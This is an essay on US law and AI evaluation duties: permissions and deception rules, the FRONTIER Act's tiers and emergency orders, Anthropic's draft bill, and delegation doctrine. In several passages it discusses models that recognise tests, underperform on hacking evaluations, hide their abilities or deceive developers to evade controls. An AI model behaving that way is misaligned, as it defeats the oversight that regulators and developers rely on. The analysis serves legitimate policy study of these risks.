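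**Vagueness.** The developer can hardly claim not to understand the hacking rule. The permissions rule is almost as clear if the protocol states what the model may do in each run. If the protocol leaves some permissions implied, the developer can reasonably argue that the rule was vague in the runs where the model broke an unstated limit. In Gray Swan's storage example, that argument would depend largely on whether anyone had told the agent to leave other teams' files alone.

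A rule that uses the phrase "disposed to deceive" leaves open whether a bluff in a card game or an honest mistake counts as deception, and how many lies make a disposition. A court might still uphold the rule, but the agency would struggle to fine a developer without warning it first.

**Due process.** Under the hacking rule, the developer should receive the logs and perhaps a retest on fresh tasks. Under the permissions rule, it should receive the same, plus a chance to dispute how the testers labelled each run. It would have to overturn 20 of the 45 violations to get down to the limit of 25, so it has good reason to request all 45 transcripts and the definition the testers applied. Under the deception rule, a repeat run can't settle whether the official's overall impression is right, so the developer would need the full reasons and all the conversations the official read, including those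 in which the model told the truth. It would also have a stronger claim to a hearing.

The deception rule does badly on all three grounds, but that comparison alone doesn't show whether this is because the rule concerns a disposition or because it is loosely worded. To separate the two explanations, suppose a fourth rule applied the duties to any model that an official found "dangerously good at hacking". This rule concerns a capability, but its wording is as loose as the deception rule's.

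| Objection | Half of the hacking tasks | "Dangerously good at hacking" | Over 5% of protocol runs | "Disposed to deceive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't tell where the line is | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another tester can't repeat the finding | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Officials may treat similar models differently | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The result depends on the chosen situations | Somewhat | Somewhat | Heavily | Heavily |
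| People may disagree about what the model did | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| A suspicious model may hide what the law targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The objections in the top three rows arise when a rule leaves judgments unspecified, so they apply to both loose rules and to neither specified one. Dependence on the chosen situations and disagreement about what the model did are more serious problems for findings about dispositions, even when the rule is precise. Concealment affects both kinds of finding, since a model can underperform on a hacking test or behave unusually well in a permissions test. It's probably worse for dispositions, because a tester can push a model to show a skill, but pushing it to misbehave changes what the tester is trying to measure.

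The permissions rule would therefore be harder to defend than the hacking rule but easier than a "dangerously good at hacking" standard. That ranking assumes the statute lets the agency choose the measure. If Congress required "objective terms", as in *Chrysler*, the protocol would be easier to defend if it counted only violations that software can detect, such as the use of a forbidden password. If Congress instead required the agency to measure how models behave in ordinary use, the permissions rule could fail for the same reason as the vacuum-cleaner test in *Dyson*. A model that identifies 96% of runs as possible tests may behave differently in ordinary use, even if its scores are consistent.

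## How can a law build evaluation duties to withstand challenge?

Congress can write a statute that settles many of the questions developers would otherwise raise in court, such as who must test a model and what officials may do about a bad result. But wording that makes a duty easier to defend in court often makes it less effective at stopping a dangerous model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows both effects. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a broader discussion draft from June, which placed the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*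 from Rep. Trahan's office. The July bill added a power to stop a model in an emergency, which the summary of the June draft does not list.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill sorts developers into tiers by training compute and money, with the money totaled over the previous 36 months. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier before it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
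| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

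Congress would set these numbers itself, so no court could review them for arbitrariness. But a start-up could spend $3 billion on a dangerous model, sell almost nothing, and stay in the bottom tier without a risk framework or an auditor.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would fill in the details through notice and comment, which addresses the objection that succeeded in *NicQuid*. But the bill allows only 180 days to issue the rules for frameworks and for verifiers, which is about as fast as agencies ever manage. A rushed agency is more likely to leave a serious comment unanswered, as the EPA did in *Ohio*.

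The text also needs proofreading. It numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but later refers to them by letters that don't exist. The list of punishable violations by very large developers includes a subsection that gives them no duties and omits the one that requires them to keep records. Judges would probably work out which definitions the letters refer to, but they would be reluctant to add a penalty that Congress had left out.

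### When do the benefits outweigh a catastrophe?

The bill's central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. These include helping someone make a weapon and escaping the developer's control.

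This standard would be hard to apply consistently. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model will produce $2 billion a year in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and the other at 3%, the first will calculate an expected loss of $1 billion a year and accept the safeguards, while the second will calculate $3 billion and reject them. No existing evaluation can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. The verifiers would also have to forecast the benefits, which the bill doesn't define.

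The standard also has a safety problem, because it compares total benefits with total expected losses. A model with $50 billion in benefits and $3 billion in expected losses would pass even if a $10 million safeguard could halve those losses. Congress could fix this by requiring every safeguard that reduces expected losses by more than it costs. That would still involve estimates, but a judge could more easily follow an argument about one safeguard than one about the whole value of a model.

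In practice, verifiers are the most exposed to the standard. A would-be verifier gets a licence only if every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. It can lose the licence if a model it approved falls short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. A very large developer has to respond to its verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill sets no penalty for inadequate mitigation alone. The first lawsuit over the standard could therefore come from a verifier that lost its licence because of a risk nobody had foreseen.

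The bill treats dispositions more cautiously. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This rule gives the government evidence from real incidents, which courts trusted more in the broadcasting cases. But a developer that found the same deception in a test designed to provoke it wouldn't have to file an incident report within 72 hours.

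### How the emergency orders would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process begins with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time.

After that, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define "adequate". It makes no exception for classified material, so it gives developers more access to the evidence than *Ralls* did. A Secretary who relied on a classified hacking test would have to disclose it to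 the developer.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If a developer requested a hearing on day 5, the Secretary would have until day 35 to decide, and the order would expire a week after the decision unless a final order replaced it. If the Secretary hadn't decided by day 45, the provisional order would lapse and no final order could follow. The government can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

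A final order lasts 90 days and needs written findings with the facts and main reasons. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. That suits AI models because a developer may fix a problem within weeks.

If the Secretary has published testing methods that bear on the finding, officials must apply them and attach a technical assessment. But the section doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. Because publishing a good protocol would oblige the Secretary to follow it and give the developer something to challenge, the Secretary has an incentive to publish nothing and skip the assessment. Congress could remove this incentive by setting a deadline for publishing the methods and taking public comments on them.

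The definition of "imminent" is also ambiguous. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and "present" could describe the risk rather than the disaster. The government could therefore argue that a model qualifies as soon as the risk exists, even if any disaster is years away. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean the disaster is close. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would choose between these readings itself.

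### When could a developer go to court?

The federal district court in Washington, D.C. would have exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to emergency orders. It could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during a challenge unless the court suspended it. Sending every challenge to one court would let it develop some expertise and would avoid the kind of conflict that arose over Anthropic's supply-chain designations.

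No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. A developer that complained only about how officials had treated it would have to wait. If the provisional order expired without a final order, the text seems to leave that developer with no review. The order against Fable 5 lasted 19 days, and an order of that length could begin and end without a court ever being able to hear such a complaint.

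The gap would itself invite a constitutional challenge. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a law barring every court from hearing a serious constitutional claim would raise a serious constitutional question. Congress could avoid the problem by letting the Washington court review a provisional order after it expires, and by allowing a quick ruling on whether there really was no time for notice.

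The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. Officials could therefore not use export controls for that reason, but they could still give a different one, such as keeping a model away from foreign nationals. The developer would then have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext, as Anthropic did in California.

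Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order also covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. Courts are less tolerant of vague wording in criminal law, so the Secretary would be wise to list the affected models by name.

### Asking a court first

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, rather than defend the block afterward. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack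 or a model evading its developer's controls.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. Evaluators would need no licence, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft would require judges to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available.

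Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended requiring the government to go to court before it can halt a model. He said that this power is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and compared the proposal to existing law on urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He also accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power. Anthropic's own experience makes the worry about abuse easy to understand, since even an unlawful order can stop a model if the developer complies before a judge reviews it.

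Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, disagrees with Cimino. He argues that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it later. He notes that officials already did this with Fable 5, and says a formal procedure with a quick appeal would be much better. He adds that the evaluator, whom the developer chooses, may be the government's only source of information inside the company.

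Anthropic's version would be easier to defend in court. A neutral judge would hear the developer before it lost anything, which would address most due process complaints, and there would be no agency order to challenge as arbitrary. But the government would give up the deference it got in *Baltimore Gas* on uncertain science. It would have to convince a judge that its experts were right, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would only have to show that they were reasonable.

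The workplace safety law that Cimino mentioned lets a judge stop a dangerous activity without first notifying the employer, but for no more than five days. As a possible compromise, Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model immediately but require a judge's approval within a similar period. The judge would still need to be able to assess a technical record within days, so the published testing methods would matter even more.

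Neither proposal is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Anthropic's text was still a discussion draft in October, when the company said it would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the changes would clarify that states keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

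### How much power can Congress hand over?

Both bills use private evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act also leaves many choices to officials. The Supreme Court's latest major ruling on such arrangements is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or cap. The Federal Communications Commission sets the rate every quarter, using projections from the private non-profit company that runs the fund.

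Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had handed its taxing power to the Commission, which had then passed it to a private company. The Fifth Circuit held that the two delegations together were unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency should pursue and the limits of its power, and that broader powers call for more guidance. The statute told the Commission to raise what was "sufficient" for the programme, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum. The statute also described who should benefit and what kinds of service to support.

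The challengers wanted a numerical limit. Kagan replied that requiring one would allow a statute with an absurdly high cap but forbid one with real limits stated in words. Congress therefore doesn't have to put a test score or a compute figure in an AI law.

The FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test. The Under Secretary must set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking into account factors such as better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Even "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is probably enough guidance for an agency writing rules. The same phrase would be a much weaker basis for a fine, because a developer could object that it was vague.

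Private evaluators raise a separate problem, the delegation of government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for everyone else. In *Consumers' Research*, by contrast, the private company only made projections and kept the accounts. The Commission appointed its board, approved the rate and could reverse its decisions.

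The licensed verifiers would mostly be in the same safe position. They would choose benchmarks, write reports and recommend changes, but only the Secretary could stop a model and only a court could impose a fine. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. But if the future rules on "mandating corrective action" made a verifier's recommendation binding before any official had reviewed it, the developer would have a serious argument that a private company was regulating it.

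The courts haven't settled how much enforcement a private body can do. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that a private horse-racing authority couldn't investigate and punish people under federal law with so little government supervision, while two other appeals courts had upheld the same scheme. In June 2025, the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. Until this is settled, Congress would be safer letting only government officials impose penalties.

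The bill would also be much easier to defend with one added sentence letting the Secretary of Commerce reverse the Under Secretary's rules. The bill lets the Secretary appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which the Constitution allows only for "inferior" officers, whose work a more senior official directs. A developer could argue that someone who writes national AI rules isn't inferior. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about a health panel in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* because the health secretary could remove the panel's members at will and block their recommendations.

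### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary would review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. Changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. These rules would protect smaller developers from a sudden expansion of the law and keep the thresholds from covering hundreds of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

But the most worrying effect of better algorithms is that developers could get the same dangerous capability from less compute. If they needed only a tenth as much, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could match one that now takes 2 × 10²⁶. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take algorithmic progress into account, but officials couldn't lower the threshold to cover that model. They also couldn't issue an emergency order against it, because those orders apply only to frontier models.

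The Institute for Law & AI's analysis of frontier-model definitions treats this as a question of what to put in the statute and what to leave to regulations. An agency can revise a definition faster than Congress can, but the major questions doctrine and the end of deference to agencies' legal interpretations have made ambitious revisions riskier. Congress can reduce that risk by expressly authorising revisions and stating their purpose and limits.

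A law could, for example, let the agency raise or lower the threshold by up to a factor of ten without new legislation. It could also let the agency designate an individual model below the threshold if that model did as well as covered models on a published test. The EU AI Act already includes a similar power. If a developer challenged a designation, the ruling would affect only that model and leave the general threshold in place.

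Updating matters more when a federal law displaces state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. The June draft would have displaced state laws on model development for only three years, but the July bill has no expiry date. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, argues that if Congress displaces many state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

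The bill also has no fallback if a court strikes down a federal rule. If judges set aside the licensing regulations, for instance, very large developers might have no verifiers to hire, and states still couldn't require developers to use them. Congress could provide that state laws apply again whenever the matching federal rule isn't in force. That would also give developers a reason not to sue, since winning might leave them subject to several state laws.

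### What each drafting choice gains and costs

A law can combine several of the following approaches, and the FRONTIER Act already does.

| Choice | Gain in court | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Require tests and disclosure | No score triggers a penalty, so there is less to dispute | A developer can publish a bad result and release the model |
| Use compute to decide who must test | Developers can calculate their status in advance | Efficient but dangerous models may escape testing |
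| Presume a danger unless the developer disproves it | The developer has to produce the evidence | A model that hides its abilities may help the developer do so |
| Publish a protocol with error limits | The result is repeatable, and chance errors are rare | Developers can train to the test, and some models over the line escape |
| Let tests inform a decision without determining it | One faulty test need not ruin the decision | Officials may move slowly or explain away a bad result |

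Disclosure duties are the easiest to pass and to defend. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Developers can still object that disclosure duties compel speech. The larger weakness is that these laws rely on embarrassment to stop a dangerous release.

Presumptions are stronger, and American courts accept them fairly readily. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a presumption that a coal miner with black lung disease and at least ten years in the mines had contracted it from mining. The Court required only a rational connection between the known fact and the presumed one, and the mining company could still offer contrary evidence. A presumption that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations have dangerous capabilities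 would probably pass that test today, but it would become harder to justify if hundreds of ordinary models crossed the threshold.

It is hard to decide what a developer should have to show to rebut a claim that its model is dangerous. Its best evidence would be the model failing dangerous tasks, but a model can fail because the tester didn't try hard enough. Congress could require a licensed verifier to run those tests with the tools a determined attacker would have. This would cost the developer of a harmless model more, but it would make a successful rebuttal stronger evidence of safety.

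For published protocols, graduating the consequences removes much of the conflict between accuracy and safety. Suppose the threshold is passing 50% of 200 independent hacking tasks. A law could impose full security duties at 113 passes or more, no duties at 87 or fewer, and temporary safeguards and a retest on fresh tasks in between. A model with a true pass rate of exactly 50% would score in the middle band about 92% of the time. A model with a true rate of 55% would reach the top band only about 36% of the time, but it would face no duties well under 1% of the time. With a single cutoff at 113, it would face no duties 64% of the time.

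Graduated duties also fit the American rule that more harmful decisions need more procedure. A score alone could trigger temporary safeguards that impose little burden. A suspension should depend on a broader finding, since a hacking score doesn't show how a model behaves or how well its safeguards work. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach in its emergency orders, where the technical assessment accompanies the Secretary's finding but doesn't determine it. Congress could also require officials to explain any decision that goes against the test results. A court would then have reasons to review, and officials could still stop a model that had passed every test but was causing trouble in use.
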